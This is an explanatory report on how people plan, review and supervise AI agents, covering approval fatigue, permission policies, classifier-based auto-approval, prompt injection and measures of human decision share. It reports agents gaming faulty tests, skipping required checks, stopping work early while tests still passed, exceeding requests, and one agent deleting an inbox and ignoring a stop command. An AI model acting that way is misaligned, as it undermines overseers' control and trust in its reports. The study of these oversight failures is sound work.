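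The models differed in how closely they followed the plan. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easy bugs but followed the plan more closely on hard ones. The two DeepSeek models often wrote the test before looking through the code. All four models still repaired more bugs with the standard plan than with none, and repeating the plan every five steps helped further. A plan missing an important phase was generally worse than no plan.

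Departing from the plan sometimes helped. Some agents following the plan wrote a faulty reproduction test and then kept changing the code to make it pass. Without the plan, the same model skipped the test and fixed the bug, although the solution may have been in its training data.

With an enforced plan, outside software gives the agent one step at a time and holds back the next until the agent reports on the current one. In *One Step at a Time*, Schabert and Peters (2026) compared this with giving agents the same procedure all at once. They ran 15,475 trials of business procedures, such as classifying dangerous goods and sorting customer complaints.

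| Model | Runs that followed the procedure, advisory → enforced | Runs on the most common path, advisory → enforced | Change in correct answers (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 76% → 95% | 53% → 58% | +2.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86% → 97% | 65% → 78% | −2.5 |
| GLM 5 | 92% → 99% | 70% → 77% | −4.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95% → 99% | 74% → 79% | −3.8 |

Enforcement was best at stopping agents from skipping an entire procedure. In one procedure for vetting business customers, 31% to 49% of correct answers, depending on the model, came from runs that skipped the required checks. Enforcement cut that share to between 0% and 8%. A bank that has to prove it vetted a customer would give up a few points of accuracy for this reduction.

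The gain in consistency is less certain. Only DeepSeek and GLM kept to one path clearly more often under enforcement. A run counted as following the procedure if the agent used at least half the expected tools. When Schabert and Peters required all of them, enforcement lowered GLM's score from 87% to 84% and Kimi's from 89% to 83%.

Enforcement also costs two to three times as much to run, and it works badly when the right next step depends on what comes later. Averaged over the four models, the share of runs that both followed the procedure and got the right answer fell by 21.6 points on a video classification task with many branches and by 14 points on a referral fraud detection task. An agent that sees only the current step can't look ahead or make up for a badly written procedure. In a pilot run, a customer service procedure had agents decide whether to escalate a complaint before checking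 whether it was already resolved. Agents followed the instructions and escalated, and accuracy was 14 points lower than with the advisory version. Correcting the order reduced the gap to four points.

If the organiser enforced the workshop plan, the agent would order 45 lunches every time. With an advisory plan, it might notice the extra names on the form and order 60, or it might ignore the form and guess.

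### When a review catches mistakes and when it only reassures

A review works when the reviewer knows something the model doesn't and the plan shows where that knowledge matters. An organiser who knows that people sign up their colleagues can object if step 1 is "count the rows on the registration form", but would probably approve "establish the number of attendees".

Software developers often run into this. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten practitioners about the plans their coding agents produce. One described a plan that was impossible because of a network restriction documented deep in another team's wiki. Another said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". A reviewer who is also unaware of a restriction won't notice that the plan violates it.

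Many people also review plans too quickly to catch much. Six of the ten skimmed plans, limited their reading time or approved plans without checking them, and one said that repeated confirmation requests had trained them to keep pressing Enter. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect the result. That is reasonable for code in a test copy, but less so for booking a hall, where the deposit may be non-refundable.

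Felder and colleagues then built Waypoint, a tool that makes a plan easier to question. It lists the plan's assumptions separately, with the evidence for each or a warning that there is none, and ends each phase with a check. Sixteen developers each planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. Agents then built all 32 features without further help.

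With Waypoint, developers spent an average of 18.0 minutes reviewing and revising, compared with 8.2 in the ordinary mode. They asked for tests or evidence 20 times instead of six, and corrected or added to what the software should do 15 times instead of seven. In the ordinary mode, more of their requests were about how the plan looked.

They were also more willing to let the agent go ahead (3.9 out of 5, compared with 3.4), but they did not do significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. A quiz that short could have missed a modest improvement, but the results are also consistent with a review that reassured people without helping them understand more.

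All 32 features passed every test of the required behaviour, but 16 features that agents built without a plan did too, so the tests can't show that reviewing the plans helped. The tests also missed a good deal. For example, one feature from the ordinary mode passed even though the agent had stopped before building the planned web and mobile parts.

The clearest difference was in how often agents carried out the developers' own requests. They carried out 31 of the 33 that Felder and colleagues could trace from Waypoint plans, but only 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. In six of the seven failures in the ordinary mode, agents did not do the requested tests, final checks or delivery in stages. The two sets of requests differed, so the comparison is rough, but agents seem more likely to carry out a request tied to a specific check. The organiser could apply this to step 1 by having the agent list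 everyone it has counted, by name, before it books the hall.

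## Supervising an agent while it carries out the plan

Once the organiser accepts a plan, the agent can start writing to venues and ordering lunch. The organiser can approve every action in advance, or only the risky ones, such as paying a deposit. The organiser can also watch the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, or leave it alone and answer its questions, such as whether a hall without parking would do. Many people mix these methods. Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common and their makers can count approvals and interruptions.

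### The cost of approving every action

If the job produces 200 requests for permission, answering them at 10 seconds each takes about 33 minutes. But if one request arrives every two minutes, the job lasts almost seven hours, and the agent sits idle whenever the organiser leaves the desk. Spending two seconds on each request cuts the answering time to under seven minutes, but two seconds is too short to check a caterer's terms.

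In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of being faster. In the survey, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the real share is probably higher, since people tend to describe their own habits favorably.

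This loss of attention is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) says that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the organiser's attention fell in the same way, they would miss about 19 out of 20 dangerous actions in the last 150 of the 200 requests.

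The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its product. But low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because the stakes were the same throughout. Fatigue doesn't explain everything either, because people approved most of the dangerous commands even when fresh.

Part of the trouble is that the requests usually show a command and leave the user to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval of everything. In 31, including a few of the same reports, the request didn't include enough information for the user to make an informed choice. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it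 authorises whatever the script contains.

### Asking only about risky actions

An agent can ask for approval less often if someone decides in advance which actions need it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who worked outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and money. Eleven actions were necessary to do what they had asked. The other seven went beyond the request, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or posting publicly that the user was travelling.

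One group had to approve each action. In the second, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten. People in the third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| Who decided what needed approval | Unrequested actions blocked | Permission requests per person | Time per person, including setting rules |
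|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody; every action needed it | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| The person, through standing rules | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions, although the difference from the model-reviewed group was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions themselves during the day. They approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps they assumed that their rules had already removed the bad ones, but the experiment can't confirm that. They felt as much in control as people in the other groups.

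The model correctly flagged all seven unrequested actions for review, but people still approved 46% of them. Some of those approvals were reasonable. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which the user might well appreciate, while 21% let it announce the trip publicly.

A rule spares the organiser a later decision only if it settles the matter in advance. "Never post publicly" does this, but with "ask before spending money" the organiser still has to decide whether to spend it later in the day, possibly at the end of a long list.

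### Letting a second model approve

With automatic approval, a second model judges the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve most of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one version. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the user's project, go ahead without review. Everything else, such as running a command or contacting a website, goes to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. A fast filter, designed to block too much, first gives a yes or no. The classifier then reasons at length about the actions the filter flagged.

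The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files it has read. This is meant to prevent the agent's arguments, or text on a hostile web page, from leading the classifier to a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, it returns a reason and the agent looks for a safer way to proceed. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system turns to the user. If the organiser had said "find a hall" and the agent tried to pay a deposit, the classifier should block the payment, because the instruction didn't include paying for the hall.

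On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5%, and the two stages together 0.4%. But in 52 real cases where the agent had gone further than the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For instance, a request to tidy up a code change doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

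The classifier did better than people on the dangerous commands from the experiment with 1,053 testers, blocking 937 of them, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Adding a distracted person to the classifier would therefore have raised the total only to 943. But Anthropic accepts that auto mode may be worse for someone who carefully reads every request, and it recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

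Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested turned up in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans in August. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Cursor, a rival coding tool, has made a similar system the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and that the user is interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats. Some business customers had previously seen about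 40% of actions blocked.

Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, which matters because a command's text may not show what the command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a standard clean-up command that removes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it calls. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sealed container. A model then reads a short report of what changed and either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Of 682 programming tasks with a possible harmful outcome, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. When the harm was hidden inside a tool that the agent had to run, 7.8% of tasks ended in harm with Caper and at least 35.3% with each of the other systems.

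Caper can do this because changes inside a container are reversible. It blocks outgoing connections during the trial run, since nothing can undo an action that has reached the outside world. An agent could rehearse deleting the organiser's guest list this way, but not paying the caterer.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted in August that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions constantly, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Willison was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. Willison wanted more independent confirmation, and doubted that any reviewer could catch a seemingly ordinary software package whose setup instructions lead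 the agent to download a malicious one. Willison preferred to limit what an agent can reach. The organiser could, for example, give the agent a prepaid card with €3,000 on it instead of access to the company account.

### Interrupting the agent and answering its questions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the largest study of supervision in everyday use. It draws on millions of interactions with Claude, some in Claude Code and others through the public API, which other companies' software uses to call the model. In Claude Code, the researchers could follow whole sessions. They timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it.

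People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, since beginners who approve each step have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong.

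The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They lengthened steadily instead of jumping when a new model came out, which suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks or improvements to the product contributed. They shortened somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, and the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

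The agent also stopped on its own, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To collect diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
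| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When the agent offers a choice between approaches, it hands a planning decision back to the person. This can be more useful than a permission request, because it tells the organiser that a choice exists. An agent that asks "the cheap hall or the one by the station?" gives the organiser a say in the plan that 12 requests to send an email would not. But the method depends on the agent recognising that it is unsure, and the study's results don't show whether the agent stopped at the right moments.

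The API data cover a wider range of work, but the researchers could see only individual actions. In a sample of 998,481 actions, 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, 73% seemed to have a person involved somehow, and 0.8% looked irreversible. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Claude classified the actions and often labeled them as having human involvement when there was none, so the true rates of involvement are probably lower.

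The study covers one company's models, and the Claude Code results are mostly about software, which people can test before they use it more easily than they can test an agent's choice of caterer. At the time, Claude Code required manual approval unless the user changed the setting, so some of the rise in automatic approval only reflects people finding the setting. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder jobs.

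Newer figures show that many people have given up manual approval. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users had either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about commands. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as under the old default. That figure can't be compared with the 5% and 9% from February, because much of the gain comes from removing permission requests, which interrupt the user. Neither publication gives a newer figure for how often users interrupt the agent.

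### Where published workflows ask for a person

People also decide where to put human checks when they design a job that will run repeatedly. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* examined 50 reusable sets of instructions for coding agents from the Loop Library, a public collection. Of these, 36% included human approval, mostly before actions that destroy something, affect a live system, spend money or reach outsiders. Only one set relied mainly on a person to check the finished work, while 70% used automatic tests or fixed rules.

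Human approval is much rarer on n8n, a platform where people build automations by connecting apps and models on a diagram. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 published n8n workflows that use language models. In 167 of them (2.8%), a person had to give approval before the model's output could lead to an action in an outside service, such as sending a message. In another 4,101 (68%), the output could reach an outside service without human approval, although most of these workflows first passed it through automatic logic, such as a format check.

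One n8n template has a well-designed approval step. After a model improves a submitted text, the workflow sends it to a reviewer by email or Slack. The workflow publishes the text if the reviewer approves it, follows a separate path if the reviewer rejects it, and passes the request to a manager if nobody answers in time. If an organiser doesn't plan for unanswered requests, an agent may wait days for permission to book a hall and lose the booking to somebody else.

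The 36% and the 2.8% aren't comparable, since the first comes from a small collection for programmers and the second from a search that accepted only explicit signs of human approval. Public templates are often teaching examples, and a company may add approvals before using one. A workflow can also keep a person in charge without an approval step. In another n8n template, a model saves its email replies as drafts, so a person still has to press "send". Even so, many people who publish automations seem content to let a model's output reach the outside world unread.

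### Whether fewer approvals mean less oversight

Anthropic argues that experienced users who approve fewer actions aren't supervising less, but have moved their attention to the moments that matter. It says good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters".

The reply is right about the approvals people have given up, because a check that catches 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands provides little protection and loses much of that as the session goes on. People also push back more when they have something substantial to judge. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of individual permission requests. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 70% of respondents said they watched more closely when the work was important or risky, and 69% said they interrupted, redirected or stopped the agent when necessary.

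There is weaker evidence that people direct the freed attention to the right places. In the same survey, 52% checked the result once the agent had finished, which is too late to stop an email or a payment, and 40% let the agent run with little active monitoring. Nearly a third paid less attention after the agent had proved reliable. Deadlines also affect how closely people check. One interviewee with three hours to deliver said they wouldn't read anything and would ship the code if it passed a test.

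Interruption rates are also poor evidence of vigilance. Users interrupt only 9% of turns, and their reasons for interrupting in the February study include slowness and having had enough help. Nobody has measured how many harmful actions people stop by interrupting. Some actions happen too fast to stop, and an attempt to stop the agent may fail. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and kept going when told to stop.

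Automatic approval fills part of this gap, but it checks less than the organiser would. A classifier can block a payment that nobody authorised, but it would normally allow an authorised payment for a gloomy hall, or for one with 45 seats when 60 people are coming.

Some experienced users therefore keep manual approval for a few kinds of action. Among the customers Vorwerck interviewed for Anthropic, one engineer checks every step by hand when the agent touches live infrastructure. Another doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. The organiser could likewise approve only the hall deposit, the lunch order, the two speakers' offers and the public announcement. At two minutes each, these five approvals take 10 minutes instead of 33 and leave enough time to notice how many seats the hall has.

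## How much of the deciding people still do

A workshop organiser who approves five actions instead of 200 makes fewer decisions but may still decide everything important about the event. Whether the human role is shrinking depends on what one measures: the number of decisions people make, their share of all decisions, or how much their decisions matter.

### Counting decisions and weighing them

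Suppose the workshop involves 100 decisions, from the topic to the brand of coffee, and the organiser makes 25 of them. The next year, the organiser and a better agent put on a three-day conference that involves 400 decisions. The organiser again makes 25, so their share drops from 25% to about 6%. Someone worried about losing control would cite the smaller share, while someone selling agents would point out that the organiser can now put on a conference with the same effort.

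Neither figure shows which decisions the organiser makes. A weighted share does. Each decision gets a weight *w* according to how much depends on it, and

weighted share = (total *w* of the person's decisions) ÷ (total *w* of all decisions).

Suppose 25 of the 400 conference decisions, such as the theme, the budget and the main speaker, have a weight of 30 each, and the other 375 have a weight of 1. An organiser who makes the 25 big decisions makes 67% of the decisions by weight (750 of 1,125). If the organiser leaves five of those to the agent and makes five minor ones instead, such as choosing the lanyards and napkins, they still make 25 decisions, but their weighted share falls to 54%.

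It is hard to choose how much weight each decision should get. Counting the rows on the registration form seemed trivial until it put the workshop €500 over budget. Anthropic, which has published the most data on the subject, counts decisions and separates planning from execution, which is a rough form of weighting.

### Who decides in a Claude Code session

Anthropic distinguished planning decisions from execution decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions.

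A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each transcript, listed every meaningful decision, classified each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Each session therefore has two percentages, one for planning decisions and one for execution decisions.

The person's overall share depends on how many decisions of each kind a job contains. With 10 planning decisions and 90 execution decisions, the average user would make 7 of the first and 18 of the second, or 25% of the total. If the job grows to 400 decisions, still with only 10 about planning, a user who makes the same 25 decisions keeps 70% of the planning, but their share of execution falls from 20% to under 5% and their overall share falls to about 6%. The overall share can therefore fall just because the job has more details.

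The other 30% of planning decisions deserve more attention because Claude made them, choosing what to do, how to approach it or when it was finished. Claude took an average of about 10 actions per prompt, such as reading a file or running a command, but the number varied widely. It was about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. In about 2% of sessions, Claude averaged more than 100 actions per prompt.

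The main text of the study gives only one average for the whole seven months, so it doesn't show whether the split of decisions between people and Claude changed. Over that period, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent on writing and data analysis roughly doubled to 20%. The price that the average session's work would fetch on a freelance marketplace rose by an estimated 27%. If bigger jobs contain more decisions, Claude was probably making more decisions per session by April, even if its share of them stayed the same.

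Experts get more work out of each instruction than novices do. Claude rated each user from novice to expert at the task, judging by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify and who corrected whom. By this standard, an accountant who has never programmed in Python counts as an expert if they can list the rules a Python script must enforce. A typical novice's prompt set off five actions and about 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert's.

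Most of that gap comes from experts doing different work. When Anthropic compared similar tasks, months, occupations and models, each step up the five-point expertise scale came with 9% more actions and 13% more output. Over the four steps from novice to expert, this compounds to about 40% more actions and 60% more output, far less than in the raw figures.

Novices also did worse, with 15% of their sessions ending in verified success, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The comparison is partly circular, since asking for tests raises a user's expertise rating and also produces the passing tests that count as verification. But it makes sense that an organiser who asks for "a step-free hall with 60 seats near the station" can leave the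 agent alone for longer than one who asks for "a nice hall". The first organiser has already made decisions that the agent would otherwise have to ask about or might get wrong.

### Whether people hand over more than they used to

Anthropic's Economic Index has a longer series, based on conversations in the Claude chat app. It classes a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little input, and as augmentation if they work on the task with Claude, learn from it or ask for feedback. In the most hands-off kind of automation, called "directive", the person gives an instruction and Claude completes the task with minimal back-and-forth. The figures below come from the January edition (Anthropic, 2026), with the August shares of augmentation and automation calculated from the changes it reports.

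| Month of the data | Augmentation | Automation | Directive conversations (part of automation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56% | 41% | 27% |
| August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 39% |
| November 2025 | 52% | 45% | 32% |

The August figures, published in September, showed a rise in directive conversations, but more than half of that increase had gone three months later. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as file creation and memory, may have encouraged people to collaborate more. It still believed that the underlying trend was towards automation, and that the August figures had overstated its speed. The next edition doesn't strengthen that case, since augmentation edged up to 53% in February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Across 13 months, the balance in the chat app moved by about three percentage points.

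The stability may be misleading, because people have been moving some of their work out of the chat app. Suppose people bring 100 jobs to the chat app and hand over 45 of them completely. Later, they move 40 of the 100 jobs to an agent, including 30 of the 45, and let the agent do all 40. Of the 60 jobs left in the chat app, 15 are automated, so the app's automation rate falls from 45% to 25%. Across all 100 jobs, the rate rises to 55%.

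In its March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that coding tasks were moving from the chat app to its API, which carries much of the Claude Code traffic, while newer, more casual users were asking the chat app about sports results and home maintenance. Personal conversations grew from 35% to 42% of the total between November and February. The chat figures for those two months therefore cover somewhat different users and tasks.

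For the June edition of the Index, Anthropic had a model rate how much Claude decided for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. The rating was higher in Claude Code than in chat or Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, for 26 of 31 kinds of output. The average difference was 0.37 points, and about two-thirds of it came from people delegating more on the same tasks. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single prompt.

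Claude Code users choose the strongest models more often, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. Among sessions that used Sonnet, the mid-range model, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. This supports Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is largely a design choice. An agent keeps working until it marks the task as finished, without stopping after every draft for the user to reply as a chat window does.

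Fewer rounds don't necessarily mean fewer decisions, though. A single prompt can be a two-page brief that sets an article's argument, length and examples, and 13 rounds can consist of requests like "make it punchier". The 1-to-5 scale doesn't count the decisions in a prompt, so it can't show whether the blogger who used one prompt decided less.

Experience seems to make people more hands-on in chat. Users who had signed up at least six months before the March edition's sample were more likely to refine work over several rounds and less likely to just give an instruction. In Claude Code, experienced users more often let Claude act without manual approval. Both habits could develop as people learn which decisions are worth their time and stop making the others. The differences could also arise because people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample.

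No newer figure for the overall split has appeared. The June edition didn't include one, and in mid-November Anthropic's dashboard for the Index still listed 26 June as its last update.

### Limits of one company's data

All these figures describe Claude users, and Anthropic both sells Claude and did the research. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (January 2026) pointed out that the company has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary. Anthropic also benefits from the more comforting finding that people remain in charge, so it is hard to guess which way any bias runs.

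The 70% figure leaves out the cases where people decide least. Anthropic excluded "headless" sessions, in which someone launches Claude Code with a single prompt or another program launches it. For example, the average doesn't include a script that has Claude sort a company's mail every night. Anthropic says headless sessions make up a substantial share of activity.

Claude also labels its own work. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agree with a stronger model on most sessions, but two related models can make the same mistake. The sessions are also often too long and complex for people to label reliably. In the February study of supervision, Claude often reported human involvement where there was none. If it made a similar error here, the true human share of planning would be below 70%.

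A transcript also has gaps. If the organiser decided to hold a workshop before the session began, the transcript won't include that decision, although everything else depends on it, and the person's role will look too small. The transcript also won't show the halls that the agent never considered, which makes the agent's role look smaller than it was.

### When agents wait for people

Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who use agents far more than most workers do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents that employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. In the research teams the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the paper.

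People also have more to decide. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what the agents can produce. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. In response, employees spend more time on "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools to show what the agents are doing. According to the Korean summary, meta-work has risen from 10% to 22% of work. Hiring managers have started to look more for autonomy and judgement, and less for technical knowledge.

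The paper's most quoted figure is that agents wait for people about 80% of the time, but accounts of it differ. The Korean summary describes it as 80% of the time in interactive sessions. The Fortune article *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes it as 80% of session delays, which would be a much weaker claim. On either reading, waiting time is a poor measure of how much people decide, because it includes time when they are away at lunch as well as time when they are weighing a hard choice.

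In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Lorin Hochstein (2026) connects this to a pattern that researchers in cognitive systems engineering, a branch of safety science, have described since the early 1980s. They argue that automation gives people different work, not less. Hochstein also notes that the paper doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. If it doesn't matter, some of the new decisions people make may serve only to keep the agents busy.

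People's role in deciding can also shrink because fewer people have it. At Anthropic, junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 outside businesses that use Claude, where people reported hiring less but seldom laying anyone off. They also said AI was often most useful when a business redesigned jobs to suit it. Someone who directs ten agents may make more decisions than before, even though fewer people are hired to make them.

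### Longer tasks and better experiments

People's 70% share of planning would mean little if they kept it only because models couldn't plan. Evidence on whether models can plan comes mostly from AI research, where labs have good reasons to automate the work and measure their progress.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated the measurements with much longer tasks and more open-ended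 ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

Longer time horizons reduce the human share of decisions almost automatically. If a job involved ten decisions an hour, a model working alone would make ten in a one-hour task and 200 in a 20-hour task. Many would be planning decisions, such as which approach to try and when to abandon it. But the model fails half of the tasks at its horizon, so a person still has to check the result. Somebody at METR also chose each task and defined success, so the horizon measures how long a task a model can carry out, without testing whether it can choose the tasks.

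In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models decide what to try next. They gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model being tested could describe experiments and interpret the results but couldn't write code. A fixed coding agent ran each experiment and reported the score, and the model then proposed another. This continued until the model had used 40 hours on one H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours had passed.

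Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. They compared the model with this expert using

compute multiplier = (chip hours the expert needed to reach a score) ÷ (chip hours the model needed to reach it).

The formula uses the final score of whichever did worse. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best average multiplier, 2.3, equivalent to reaching in about 17 hours what took the expert 40. The uncertainty is large (1.15 to 4.37), but the whole range is above 1. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of how long they took, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

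Models can already make some planning decisions better than good researchers do. Choosing the next experiment means deciding how to use a limited budget, as an organiser does when choosing which venue to call next. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the eight problems themselves, and they say their test doesn't measure whether a model can pick a problem worth solving.

### Weak judgement without a score

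METR's November update also included tasks that depend more on judgement, and models did much worse on them. In one, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results are compatible with those from *TasteVal* because the tasks differ. In *TasteVal*, a program scores each solution, usually in under ten minutes, so a model can try several approaches and use the scores to tell which result is better. A model designing a new test has no such score, so it has to decide what counts as done by judging whether the test would measure anything important and whether the draft is good enough.

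The measures differ too. A multiplier of 2.3 means that a model reached a certain score with less computing time than an expert. It doesn't measure whether anyone would accept the result as finished work. METR's researchers judged whether a test was useful, and a test can be competent in every detail without being worth running.

*TasteVal* contains evidence for this explanation. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, along with the data and scores that a model normally uses to check its progress. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0, an earlier model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be chance. The comparison also puts the model at a disadvantage, because the experts could see the score as they worked. Still, the result suggests that much of the model's advantage depends on someone else having defined success.

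Models were also worse than experts at judging whether a result was more than chance variation. The strongest human researchers first measured how much the score varied when nothing had changed, and ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to measure this variation. An event organiser makes the same mistake by crediting a new invitation for three extra registrations in a week, when weekly registrations always go up and down by five.

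Models and human experts differ less clearly in originality. A model reviewed 540 solutions submitted by models and found none with a truly new component, but the human experts' solutions had none either, and 72% of the experts' solutions combined known methods. The problems may not have required invention, or 40 hours may be too short to invent anything.

Newsroom America points out that the way developers train models may explain why judgement lags. Developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and this is much easier when a computer can check the answer. It is hard to reward a good choice of research direction, because the choice may take years to prove right.

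The gap may still close, but progress is difficult to measure because people disagree about what good judgement is. Anthropic built a test called TASTE, unrelated to *TasteVal*, from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The model must identify the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that another human researcher would agree with those preferences only 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

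The organiser of a workshop for teachers has more reason to rely on an agent for some parts of the plan than for others. The agent can compare 40 halls on price, seats and distance from the station, and it can test two invitations if registrations come in quickly enough. No quick test can show whether teachers need a workshop at all or would rather have a free afternoon. The agent can suggest an answer, perhaps a good one, but the organiser has little reason yet to assume that its judgement is better than their own.

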